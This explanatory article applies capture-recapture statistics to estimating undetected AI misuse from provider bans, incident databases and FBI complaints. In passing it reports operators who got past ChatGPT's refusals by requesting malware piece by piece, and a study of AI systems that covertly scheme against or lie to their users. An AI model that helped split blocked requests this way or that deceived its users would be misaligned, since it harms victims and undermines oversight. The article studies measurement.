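# Estimating Undetected AI Misuse from Incomplete, Overlapping Sources

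## Misuse, the sources that detect it, and what their counts leave out

People misuse AI models in many ways, such as writing malware, running romance scams, publishing propaganda under false names and making sexual images of children. Some of this misuse comes to light when the company that runs a model bans an account, a reporter exposes a scam, a security researcher publishes an analysis or a victim files a complaint. Each of these sources detects only part of the misuse, and the amount that all of them miss has to be estimated.

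Multiple-systems estimation, also called capture-recapture, is a statistical method that uses the overlap between several incomplete records of a population to estimate how many members are missing from all of them. The greater the overlap between two separately compiled records, the fewer cases are probably missing from both. Ecologists have used the method to count fish and birds, and epidemiologists have used it to count patients missing from registers. Applying it to AI misuse is difficult from the start because the sources publish large numbers but count different things.

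### Four kinds of source

A model's provider, the company that runs it, can observe misuse most directly. Its staff have telemetry (logs of what users typed and what the model answered) and software that scans those logs for violations. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that 560 had used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware, and that 54 had used it to move around inside a network they had already broken into. No outsider could have produced that breakdown, but it covers only the banned accounts that left enough detail to study.

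A provider can see only the activity on its own product. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of accounts that targeted young men in Indonesia by posing as a dating agency. Members of the network boasted in internal messages of making thousands of dollars a day, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns*. OpenAI could not independently verify that claim, and the payments took place outside its product. A provider also cannot see what the same people do with a competitor's model or with one they run on their own computers.

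Reporters start with the harm, and two public databases collect their work. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how each one grows. The AI Incident Database depends on contributors, most of whom happen to read an article about an incident and send it in. Human editors then decide what to list. It held 1,460 incidents in 2026. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to group news articles about the same event and a language model to sort the groups. It held 9,218 incidents and another 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Both databases cover every sort of AI harm, including car crashes, so misuse makes up only part of each total.

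A case reaches these databases only if someone can detect the harm, recognises that AI played a part and keeps a record. The record must then reach a person who reports it, and the database must pick up the report and accept it as in scope. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the databases readily capture sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking victim but seldom capture slow harm to people far from any newsroom.

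Self-driving cars offer a way to check how much the filters distort the counts, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report their collisions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the regulator's figures with the AI Incident Database. The database had between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, while the regulator had up to 22 collisions. Some gap is expected, since minor collisions aren't news. More worryingly, the two series hardly moved together. Their correlation was 0.123, and allowing for late reporting raised it only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant. Multiplying the news count by a fixed number would therefore not have recovered the number of collisions. Chatbot-assisted fraud is less visible than a crash on a public street, so news coverage probably doesn't track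 it any better.

Researchers also search for cases that newspapers would not report. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, collected 183,420 transcripts of AI conversations that users had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026, and found 698 incidents in them. They were studying AI systems that covertly work against their users, not people who misuse AI. This kind of search is less likely to find misuse, because a scammer has no reason to post the evidence, whereas a user whose coding assistant has lied to them does. Researchers who study misuse therefore work mostly from traces that the misuser could not avoid leaving, such as a fake website or a batch of near-identical posts. It is often unclear from those traces which model produced the text, or whether one did.

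The fourth kind of source is complaints from victims and other users. The largest public collection is probably that of the Internet Crime Complaint Center in the United States. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and marked 22,364 of them as AI-related. Those complaints accounted for $893 million of the nearly $20.9 billion in total losses. Unlike a provider, a complainant knows how much money was sent, who received it, and what story the swindler told. But "AI-related" means only that the complaint mentions artificial intelligence. The count would therefore include someone who lost their savings to a bogus "AI trading fund" whose operators never used a model, and miss the victim of a romance scam who never suspected that a chatbot wrote the messages.

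The FBI believes that the second error is common. Investment complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million in losses, out of more than $8 billion for all investment complaints, and the FBI takes the difference as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That may well be right, but the gap can't establish it, because investment scams that used no AI would produce the same gap.

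### Why a count is not a prevalence

Prevalence is the number of cases in a stated population at a stated time, including undetected ones. Most readers who see a figure for AI misuse want to know the prevalence, but none of the figures above measures it.

The clearest illustration is the count of banned accounts that Anthropic publishes on its Transparency Hub. The company reported banning 690,000 accounts from January to June 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million from July to December 2025 (Anthropic, January 2026 update), and 11.4 million from January to June 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026 update). The same pages include the company's reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child-abuse material.

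| Half-year | Banned accounts | Rules named as grounds for a ban | Child-safety reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | Usage Policy | 613 pieces of content |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | Usage Policy, terms of service, supported regions | 5,005 pieces of content |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | Usage Policy, terms of service, supported regions | 15,079 reports |

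Bans rose more than sixteenfold in a year, but this doesn't show that misuse rose as much. From the second update onward, the stated grounds for bans include breaking the terms of service and the rules on which countries may use the product, so a student doing homework in an unsupported country can count the same as a malware author. (Anthropic may have banned people on those grounds earlier without listing them.) One person can also be counted several times by opening many accounts, or by opening more after a ban. A few bans are mistakes, which Anthropic reverses on appeal.

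Part of the increase in the child-safety column comes from better detection. In the first half-year, Anthropic described only one detection method, matching uploads against digital fingerprints of known images. By the second it had added classifiers, software that can flag material nobody has fingerprinted, and in the third it attributed 2,018 reports to a classifier for new images. The unit also changed from pieces of content to reports.

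Abraham and colleagues and Mengesha and colleagues both break a raw incident count into the same three factors, which multiply together:

*count = amount of use × harm per use × chance that someone detects and reports the harm*

If a provider's accounts quadrupled over a year and its detection software caught four times the share of violations, bans would rise sixteenfold even if the average user's behavior didn't change. Anthropic publishes its ban counts without the number of active accounts or an estimate of the share of violations it catches, so readers can't rule this out. Use can grow quickly. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures that put ChatGPT's weekly users at 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million that December.

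Dividing a count by the amount of use gives a rate, which can fall even as the count rises. Mengesha and colleagues give an example that concerns chatbot failures rather than misuse, but the same arithmetic applies. They estimated how many conversations about suicide or self-harm Americans had with chatbots, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. The harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, about 1.7 times as many, while all conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million. The rate of harmful conversations therefore fell from 60 to 33 per cent. Over the same two years, the matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to twelve, and a reader who had only the database might have concluded that chatbots had become six times as dangerous. The estimates are rough because they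 apply OpenAI's published percentages to every other chatbot, and the method gave a probability of only 59 per cent that harm per use was falling while use rose.

An insurer needs something like a rate, while a police force deciding how many investigators to hire needs a count. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) plots a ratio of incidents to usage for the insurance industry. A rate is also much harder to get for deliberate misuse, because attackers do not declare themselves and failed attacks go unreported. When Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they had to leave both unclassified. Multiple-systems estimation aims to produce a count. If it works, it removes the effect of the chance of detection and gives the true number of cases. The overlap between lists can't show whether that number is high because people use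 AI more or because a larger share of their use is misuse.

A simpler way to correct for missed cases is to multiply the reported figure. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) relays estimates from the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, that the true cost to Americans in 2025 was $148.2 billion for online crime and $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. Both estimates are about 7.1 times the corresponding losses reported to the FBI, as is the estimate for cryptocurrency losses. The federation seems to have used a single multiplier throughout. Applying it to AI-enabled fraud assumes that victims report such fraud, and recognise the AI in it, as reliably as they report fraud in general. The FBI's remark about investment scams gives a reason to doubt that.

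### Cases, lists and the hidden cell

We can use the overlap between sources to estimate the share of misuse they all missed from the data itself, without borrowing a multiplier from elsewhere. We explain the terms this method needs with an invented example.

In this hypothetical example, a *case* is one scam network that used a chatbot in the first half of a given year. A *list* is the set of cases that one source detected and recorded. A provider's list has 200 networks, a list compiled from journalism has 100, and 40 networks are on both. Each network has a *capture history*, a record of which lists it is on. Two lists give four possible histories, which form a two-by-two table.

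| | On the journalists' list | Not on the journalists' list |
|---|---|---|
| On the provider's list | 40 | 160 |
| Not on the provider's list | 60 | ? |

The two sources together list 260 different networks. The bottom right corner of the table is the *hidden cell*, the number of networks on neither list. Multiple-systems estimation is a way to estimate this number from the other three, or from a larger table when there are more lists.

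The simplest versions of the method also assume a *closed population*, one that no case joins or leaves while the sources are compiling their lists. A fish pond over a weekend comes close to that, but scam networks over six months do not. When networks come and go, "the number of scam networks" can mean several very different quantities. If ten new networks start every month and each lasts three months, then 30 are active on any given day, 60 start during a half-year, and 90 are active at some point during it, since 30 were already running when it began. Epidemiologists call the number of new cases in a period the incidence (60 here), and the number of cases that exist at one time or over one period the prevalence (30 or 90).

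Coverage of the Indonesian dating scam includes both kinds of figure. Help Net Security wrote that the network was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, which is a count at one moment. Reuters' *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) says it defrauded probably hundreds of victims a month, which is a rate. The two figures sound alike, so a careless reader could add them or take one as confirming the other.

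The invented example counts every network that was active at any point in the half-year. This definition fixes which networks belong to the population, but some are still harder to find than others. A network that shut down in January, for example, leaves little evidence for a reporter who starts investigating in May.

### One operation, several totals

Using the network as the unit needs justification, because no source has to use it and most don't. Suppose a single operation has 200 accounts at one AI provider and 100 at another, uses three AI models, and defrauds 4,000 people. Of those people, 400 complain to the FBI, and 12 of those complainants mention AI. Newspapers cover the story in three waves, several weeks apart.

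| Source | What it counts | Entries for this one operation |
|---|---|---|
| First provider's ban total | accounts | 200 |
| Second provider's ban total | accounts | 100 |
| Researchers' report | campaigns | 1 |
| AI Incident Database | incidents | 1 |
| OECD monitor | groups of news articles | 3 |
| FBI complaints marked AI-related | complaints | 12 |

The OECD monitor ends up with three entries because its software processes news in four-day windows, so it may record later articles about the same event as a new event. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they got 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general trend stories.

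Real operations are at least as hard to count as the imaginary one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the people it bans increasingly seem to use several AI models, so one operation can appear in several providers' logs without any of them knowing. The Cambodian group in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) ran investment, romance and gambling scams and also impersonated the police. The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, so that group's victims would be spread across several categories. Companies also count in different units. OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks between early 2024 and the autumn of 2025, according to the news report *Evolution not revolution*, while Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in six months of the same period. Those two figures can't be used to judge which company's models attract more misuse.

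Editors of incident databases have struggled for years to decide what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) describes Russian disinformation campaigns that run for years and change as they go. When reporters had covered one episode in enough detail, such as a deepfake aimed at Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, editors gave it its own entry. In other cases they entered a whole campaign as one incident. This is sensible for a reference work, but it is a problem for estimation because a campaign and an episode within it each count as one, so the total has no consistent unit.

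The unit of counting must be something every source could, in principle, record. That rules out accounts, which reporters and victims never see, and victims, whom providers can rarely identify. Networks are usable because a provider can group accounts that behave alike, a reporter can expose the people behind them, and complaints that name the same website or bank account can be linked to one group. But a crew of two counts as much as a compound with a thousand workers, so the total will be a poor measure of harm. Someone also has to group the records in every source by the same rule.

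Definitions differ on whether a request that a model refuses counts as misuse. A provider can treat the attempt itself as a violation. The AI Incident Database includes "near harm", meaning harm that only outside circumstances prevented, and an editor could argue either way about whether a working safeguard is such a circumstance. Under the OECD monitor's definitions, a refused request could be at most a hazard. Some users also keep trying after a refusal. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-language operators who, after ChatGPT blocked their direct requests, asked for the pieces of a malware program step by step.

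For comparing lists, a case should be something that more than one source could detect. A request that the model refused and the user then dropped has no victim and leaves nothing for a reporter to find, so only the provider's logs record it. Counting such attempts as cases would add entries to the provider's list that no other list could match, making the overlap look smaller than it is. The invented example therefore counts a network as a case only if it obtained output from the chatbot and used it on at least one target. Providers may still want to count failed attempts, but they will have to do so from their own logs.

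## Estimating the unseen cases from two overlapping sources

Filling in the hidden cell takes one multiplication and one division, and people did it long before anyone had worked out the statistics. In 1662 John Graunt used the idea to estimate the population of London, according to *Estimating Abundance in Animal and Plant Populations* (Krebs, 2021). In 1802 Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to estimate the population of France, where officials recorded about a million births a year. He picked communities with conscientious mayors and found 71,866 births a year among their 2,037,615 inhabitants, or 3.53 per cent, according to *Introduction to the handbook* (Manly, McDonald and Amstrup, 2005). If the rate was the same across France, a million births meant about 28.3 million people.

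Biologists came to the idea through tagging. They catch some fish, tag and release them, and count how many fish in a second catch have tags. *Counting the uncounted* (Hjort, 2026) credits the first published estimate of this kind to the fisheries biologist C.G.J. Petersen, who in 1896 wanted to know how many young plaice migrated into the Limfjord in Denmark. The credit is contested, and *Who captures the marks for the Petersen estimator?* (Goudie and Goudie, 2007) examines the claim that Petersen never used the formula. In 1930, Frederick Lincoln estimated the number of ducks from the leg bands returned to him, and the formula is now named after both men.

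In 1949 C. Chandra Sekar and W. Edwards Deming applied the method, previously used on animals, to records of people. They estimated birth and death rates in an area near Calcutta, as Herzog recounts in *Applications of Capture-Recapture Methods*. The All India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health, where Sekar taught, describes their technique as a comparison of two record systems, such as a survey and an official register. Names and addresses identify the people who appear in both, as tags identify recaptured animals. A biologist can at least try to take the second sample at random, but a register and a survey miss people for different reasons, and a company's account bans and a website for fraud complaints miss cases for different reasons too.

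### The Lincoln-Petersen estimate

The invented example uses a new pair of lists from here on. Suppose a provider lists 400 scam networks that used its chatbot during the half-year. An analyst groups victims' complaints by network to make a second list, which has 150 networks. Thirty networks appear on both lists.

| | On the complaints list | Not on the complaints list |
|---|---|---|
| On the provider's list | 30 | 370 |
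| Not on the provider's list | 120 | ? |

The provider had found 30 of the 150 networks in the complaints, or 20 per cent. If the two sources are independent, meaning that being in the complaints makes a network neither more nor less likely to be on the provider's list, then the provider should have found about 20 per cent of all networks. It found 400, so the total is about 2,000. Starting from the other list gives the same answer, since complaints covered 30 of the provider's 400 networks, or 7.5 per cent, and 150 is 7.5 per cent of 2,000.

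Written out, with *m* for the number of cases on both lists, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is

*total = (size of list A × size of list B) / m* = 400 × 150 / 30 = 2,000

The two sources together saw 400 + 150 − 30 = 520 networks, so the estimate for the hidden cell is 1,480. The same number comes straight from the table as 370 × 120 / 30, a form that will be useful later. (For the smaller example with 200, 100 and 40 networks, the total is 500 and the hidden cell 240.)

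### Small overlaps and the margin of error

Everything rests on the 30 matches. If chance had produced only 20, the estimate would have been 3,000, while 40 matches would have lowered it to just 1,500. Errors on the high side are larger than errors on the low side, so the formula tends to overestimate when the lists are small. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction in 1951:

*total = (size of A + 1) × (size of B + 1) / (m + 1) − 1* = 401 × 151 / 31 − 1 ≈ 1,952

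Krebs gives seven matches as the point from which this version is nearly unbiased. The usual formula for its variance appears in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025):

*variance = (A + 1)(B + 1)(A − m)(B − m) / ((m + 1)² (m + 2))*

where *A* and *B* are the sizes of the lists. For the invented lists the standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is about 296. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95 per cent interval of 1,373 to 2,532.

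That interval is symmetric even though the errors are not. *Small Sample Inference for Two-way Capture Recapture Experiments* (2023) cites earlier work showing that, for this reason, plus-or-minus intervals contain the true total less often than they should. One alternative Krebs describes is to set limits on the number of matches first and then convert those limits into totals. His table, which treats the matches as a Poisson count (the standard model for the number of chance events), gives limits of 20.33 and 41.75 for 30 observed matches. Chapman's formula converts these into a range of about 1,415 to 2,838, which extends further above the estimate than below it.

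Krebs also ran a simulation that shows what such an interval measures, which is the variation from one draw to the next when the sampling works exactly as the formula assumes. He took an artificial population of 1,000 animals, marked 400, and drew a second sample 500 times. When the second sample had 50 animals, 487 of the 500 estimates fell between 705 and 1,570. When it had 400, 478 fell between 910 and 1,105.

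With very few matches the estimate is close to worthless. If an analyst split the invented networks by country, one country might have only three matches, and a fourth would cut its Lincoln-Petersen estimate by a quarter. With no matches at all the formula divides by zero. Chapman's version still gives an estimate, 60,550 for lists of this size, but nobody should believe it. Das and Kennedy (2021), in *drpop*, point out that two lists that are identical or have no overlap carry no more information about the unseen cases than a single list would. Identical lists are more likely to mislead, because the formula then estimates that there are no unseen cases and both sources appear to have found everything.

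### Four assumptions

The estimate is valid under these conditions:

1. The population is closed while the sources compile their lists.
2. Linkage is exact. The analyst knows which records on the two lists describe the same case.
3. The lists are independent. Being on one does not change a case's chance of being on the other.
4. On at least one of the lists, every case has the same capture probability.

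Some papers, such as *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (2020), also require that neither list contain duplicates or cases from outside the population.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the population isn't closed. Suppose 1,000 networks are active at any time. In January the provider finds 400 of them. By May half of the 1,000 have dissolved and 500 new ones have replaced them, and complaints then pick up 150 of the 1,000 active networks, or 15 per cent. Of the provider's 400 networks, 200 still exist, and complaints pick up 15 per cent of those, or 30. The counts are again 400, 150 and 30, and the formula again gives 2,000, but only 1,500 networks existed at any point and only 1,000 at any one time. The table would look the same for a closed population of 2,000. It helps if both lists cover the same months, provided that a network active only in January can still appear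 on either.

Linkage errors act through the overlap too. Overlooked matches raise the total and false ones lower it.

The fourth condition is weaker than many descriptions of the method suggest. Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026), in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*, for example, introduce the Lincoln-Petersen estimate by assuming that all individuals are equally likely to be captured. Scam networks obviously are not, and if the method needed that, there would be little point in going on. But it doesn't. Let *a* be a given network's chance of being on the provider's list and *b* its chance of being in the complaints. If neither source influences the other, the expected overlap is the sum of *a × b* over all networks. That sum equals the true total multiplied by (average *a* × average *b* + the covariance of *a* and *b*), where the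 covariance is positive if networks with a high *a* tend to have a high *b*. Putting this into the formula gives, for large lists,

*estimate ≈ true total / (1 + covariance of a and b / (average a × average b))*

Unequal probabilities therefore don't bias the estimate when the covariance is zero. This happens under the fourth condition above, since a quantity that never varies can't covary with anything. Gerritse, van der Heijden and Bakker (2015), in *Sensitivity of Population Size Estimation for Violating Parametric Assumptions in Log-linear Models*, describe another case, in which the chance of capture depends on one trait for the first list and on an unrelated trait for the second. For instance, a provider might more easily find networks that write in English, while victims complain more about networks that take large sums. If language and size of theft are unrelated, these differences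 don't bias the estimate.

An example shows how much the covariance matters. Suppose there are 2,000 networks, half large and half small, and the provider finds 30 per cent of the large ones and 10 per cent of the small ones, or 400 in total. If complaints cover 7.5 per cent of both kinds, the overlap is 22.5 + 7.5 = 30 and the estimate is correct. If complaints instead cover 12 per cent of the large networks and 3 per cent of the small ones, they still cover 150 networks, but the overlap rises to 36 + 3 = 39 and the estimate falls to about 1,540. This happens without either source copying from the other, because large networks are easier to catch through both.

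### The odds ratio

Statisticians measure the dependence between two lists with an odds ratio. Among the networks on the provider's list, the odds of also being in the complaints are 30 to 370. Among the networks that the provider missed, the odds of being in the complaints are 120 to the unknown number in the hidden cell. The odds ratio is the first of these divided by the second:

*odds ratio = (30 / 370) / (120 / hidden cell) = (30 × hidden cell) / (370 × 120)*

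It is 1 if the lists are independent, above 1 if they tend to catch the same cases and below 1 if they tend to catch different ones. In the population of large and small networks above, where complaints favoured the large ones, it was about 1.45. Turning the equation round gives the hidden cell:

*hidden cell = odds ratio × 370 × 120 / 30 = odds ratio × 1,480*

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is this formula with the odds ratio set to 1. Gerritse and colleagues note that any other value multiplies the number of unseen cases.

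| Odds ratio | Hidden networks | Total | Share the provider found | Share in the complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 740 | 1,260 | 32% | 12% |
| 1 | 1,480 | 2,000 | 20% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 4,440 | 4,960 | 8% | 3% |

All three rows fit the same counts of 30, 370 and 120 networks perfectly, but the largest total is almost four times the smallest.

Data from two lists can't show which of the rows is correct. A model of two independent lists has three unknowns (the total and the two capture probabilities), and the table has three known counts. The model therefore fits any table exactly, so a poor fit can never reveal that the independence assumption was wrong. With the odds ratio as a fourth unknown, every positive value of the ratio has a matching total and pair of probabilities that reproduce the table. Larger lists don't help, because they only make the same three counts more precise.

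"The odds ratio is 1" is thus an identifying assumption about the hidden cell. It lets us estimate a total from the observed overlap, but the observed data cannot test it. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) argues that analysts too often leave this assumption unstated or treat it as one more modelling choice. It also argues that anyone who can't justify an identifying assumption from knowledge of how the lists came about should not publish an estimate. That rule is demanding, but the table above makes it hard to argue with, because reporting the middle row without a reason to prefer it is a guess.

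### Narrow intervals

None of the intervals above accounts for the odds ratio. If every count in the invented example were 100 times larger, the lists would have 40,000 and 15,000 networks, with 3,000 on both. The estimate would be about 200,000, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 194,000 to 206,000. That interval is narrow, but the total would be 496,000 if the odds ratio were really 3.

The same problem arises with a different assumption in a case where the true number was known. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) used Chapman's formula to estimate how many times parts of a large computer-checked proof are used in other files of the project. The overlap was 12,025, so sampling error was tiny, and the 95 per cent interval ran from 90,654 to 91,930. The true number was 74,660. Mistaken matches by a simple search program had made the estimate about a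 fifth too high, and the interval could not reflect that error.

Three projects compiled lists of people killed in Guatemala between 1978 and 1995, and Hjort gives the overlaps. Applying the two-list formula to each pair of lists produces totals of about 120,000, 159,000 and 168,000. The lowest is much too far from the other two for chance to explain, so at least one pair can't have been independent. An analyst who had only the pair behind the lowest figure would have reported 120,000, give or take about 3,000, with no sign that the estimate might be wrong.

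### Arguing for a range

The effect of a wrong odds ratio depends on how much of the population is hidden. Gerritse and colleagues compared two groups of foreign nationals in the Netherlands, using the official population register and a police register of people suspected of offences. They varied the odds ratio from 0.5 to 2 for both groups.

| | Share of the police list also on the population register | Total at 0.5 | Total at 1 | Total at 2 |
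|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghans, Iraqis and Iranians, 2007 | 81% | 30,679 | 33,764 | 39,935 |
| Poles, 2009 | 21% | 117,591 | 193,874 | 346,442 |

The population register covered most of the first group, so even doubling the small number of unseen people changes the total only modestly. The register missed most of the Poles, many of whom were temporary workers, and the highest estimate of their total is three times the lowest. In the invented example, the provider had found 20 per cent of the networks in the complaints, so the estimate is about as fragile as the Polish one.

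The data can't supply the odds ratio, so the analyst has to argue for a value from how each source works. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues do this for civilian deaths in the Kosovo war of 1999. They had four lists, but their preferred estimate assumes that two of them, from interviews by the American Bar Association and by Human Rights Watch, were independent. Neither project had tried to seek out or avoid witnesses who had already spoken to another project, and both had interviewed refugees across similar areas, which supports the assumption. However, Human Rights Watch chose where to interview partly from reports of abuses, which could have led it to deaths that were also easier for others to find. Assuming independence gave an estimate of 9,691 deaths (interval 8,074 to 11,308), while assuming an odds ratio of about 1.4 gave 12,942 (10,636 to 15,249). The difference is large, but both estimates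 are around ten thousand, which is precise enough for many purposes.

Sometimes only the direction of the dependence is clear. If we know that two lists tend to catch the same cases, the odds ratio is above 1 and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is a lower bound, apart from sampling error. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) develops this into a general method. The analyst sets a lower and an upper limit for the odds ratio, and the method returns a range for the total that also allows for sampling error. The paper uses it to estimate how many people inject drugs in Brussels. For the invented networks, limits of 1 and 3 would give a range of 2,000 to 4,960 before allowing for sampling error. The range is reliable only if the limits are, and defending them requires knowing how providers detect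 scam networks, how networks end up in complaints, and whether one of those events makes the other more likely.

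## How sources on AI misuse influence one another

The 400 networks on the provider's list, the 150 in the complaints and the 30 on both give a total of 2,000 only if neither source affects what the other records. Real sources do affect each other. Investigators pass on tips, editors copy published findings, and a provider's ban can stop a scam before anyone complains about it. From here on, we assume that there are 2,000 networks and that two sources that didn't affect each other would produce exactly those counts, so we can calculate how far each kind of influence moves the estimate.

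### Referrals

OpenAI learned of the Cambodian scam operation it described in July 2026 through a lead from WhatsApp, and has since passed further signals about it to other companies and the authorities. An analyst comparing WhatsApp's list of scam operations with OpenAI's would find this one on both, but the match would be no evidence of how many operations OpenAI finds by itself. Any list that the authorities compile from OpenAI's signals has the same problem.

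Epidemiologists see referrals between lists of drug users because police and probation officers often send people to treatment. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) call such people "precaptured" rather than recaptured. They compare counting them as recaptures to netting some fish, setting a few aside and then including those in the second catch.

Suppose the office that collects complaints passes 50 of its 150 networks to the provider, chosen without regard to what the provider already knows. The provider would have found 10 of them (20 per cent) on its own, so it gains 40. Its list grows to 440 and the overlap to 70, and the estimate becomes 440 × 150 / 70, or about 943. The two sources together still list the same 520 networks, but the estimate has dropped by more than half. It dropped because the formula assumes an odds ratio of 1, and the referrals have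 raised the odds ratio to 3.5.

Jones and colleagues built an artificial population of 200,000 people that shows the same effect. Its three lists were independent to begin with. The first source then referred 20 per cent of its people to the third, and the second referred 30 per cent of its people to the third. Applying the two-list formula to each pair of the resulting lists gives these totals:

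| Pair of lists | Referrals between them | Estimated total (true total 200,000) |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | none | about 199,000 |
| First and third | 20% of the first list | about 151,000 |
| Second and third | 30% of the second list | about 118,000 |

The pair without referrals comes within 1 per cent of the truth. With real lists, the trouble is knowing which pair that is.

Researchers also send leads to AI providers. SentinelLabs, the research arm of a security company, reported on AkiraBot, a program that used OpenAI's models to write spam for website contact forms. AkiraBot got its messages onto at least 80,000 sites. According to the AI Incident Database's *Malicious actors* page, OpenAI said the program's access key was disabled after SentinelLabs' disclosure.

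Often an outsider can't tell whether a match came from a referral. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes banned accounts whose Korean-speaking operators were working on malware, and mentions that some of the evidence overlapped with a report by the security company Trellix. The overlap is a referral if OpenAI's investigators started from Trellix's report, but an independent second detection if they found the accounts first and compared notes afterwards (assuming both companies were looking at the same people, which OpenAI couldn't confirm). OpenAI doesn't say which came first. It is more explicit in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which says that X appears to have suspended all the fake accounts in one group independently of OpenAI's assessment, the kind of match that multiple-systems estimation needs.

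### Copied entries

Incident 1054 in the AI Incident Database comes from a report Anthropic published in April 2025. The report covered several separate cases of misuse, including a service that ran more than 100 social media bots, an attempt to get into security cameras with leaked passwords, a recruitment fraud aimed at Eastern Europe, and a novice developing malware. Anyone who compared the database with Anthropic's bans would find these cases in both, although the database's editors hadn't detected any of them.

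The same database has an entry for AkiraBot, based on SentinelLabs' report. Researchers, a provider and a public database have therefore each recorded AkiraBot, but all three records come from one detection.

A provider that receives a referral can at least check it against its own logs to weed out mistakes, but copying an entry doesn't add even that check. Like referrals, copied entries lower the estimate. Suppose whoever compiles the complaints list adds 50 networks from the provider's published reports that no victim had complained about. The list grows from 150 to 200 and the overlap from 30 to 80, so the estimate falls to 400 × 200 / 80 = 1,000. If the compiler noted where each entry came from, deleting the 50 copied networks restores the original counts.

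Copying between sources is harder to notice when the data change form. The AI section of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study of security breaches, came out of research with Anthropic and covered 793 attackers, according to Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap*. A reader could easily mistake the report for a separate source on AI misuse, because it draws on cases from police forces, forensic firms, law firms and insurers, among others. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives Anthropic's own longer account of the 832 banned accounts described earlier, and confirms that some of those results went into Verizon's report. The two figures probably describe many of the same accounts, although they look like separate samples of similar size. Anthropic anonymised its data, so an outsider can't check how many accounts appear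 in both.

### Bans that end a case early

Influence can also make the overlap too small. If a provider shuts down a network's accounts in February and the network gives up, the people it would have swindled in March never file complaints. Complaints prevented this way can't be documented directly, but the cases in Incident 1054 are possible examples. Anthropic banned the accounts and could not confirm that their owners had used the results, so some of the bans may have come before there was a victim.

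Statisticians call a list *absorbing* if cases leave the population once they are recorded on it. The usual example is a death register, since a hospital cannot admit a patient who has already died. A list of bans is absorbing to the extent that bans end cases.

In the invented example, 30 of the 400 networks that the provider bans would have drawn a complaint during the half-year if left running. If bans and complaints are both spread evenly over the six months, the provider bans about 15 of those 30 before anyone complains about them. The complaints list therefore shrinks to 135 and the overlap to 15. The estimate becomes 400 × 135 / 15 = 3,600, nearly double the true total.

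Schaller, Titman and McCrea (2026) developed a model for this situation in *A Continuous-Time Markov Chain Framework for Population Size Estimation from Multi-List Data*. A Markov chain is a process that moves between states, with the chance of each move depending only on the current state. Here the state of a case is the set of lists it is on. Every case starts on no list. Each source adds cases to its list at some rate, and the model can raise or lower that rate for cases already on another list. These rates determine the probability of every capture history at the end of the period. The analyst can therefore look for the rates and the total number of cases that best reproduce the observed counts, without knowing any dates.

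To make a list absorbing, the analyst sets to zero every rate that leads out of a state containing that list. A banned network may then have a complaint from before its ban but can't gain one afterwards. For a list of bans with rate *a* and a list of complaints with rate *b*, over a period of length 1, the probabilities are:

- neither list: *e*^−(*a* + *b*)
- complaint only: *e*^−*a* × (1 − *e*^−*b*)
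- ban only: *a* / (*a* + *b*) × (1 − *e*^−(*a* + *b*))
- both lists: whatever remains

With 2,000 networks, *a* = 0.223 and *b* = 0.078, this model gives about 120 networks with only a complaint, 385 with only a ban and 15 with both, matching the counts in the example above. An analyst who fitted the model to those counts would estimate about 2,000 networks, whereas the Lincoln-Petersen formula gives 3,600. As with the independence model, the good fit is not evidence that the model's assumption is true.

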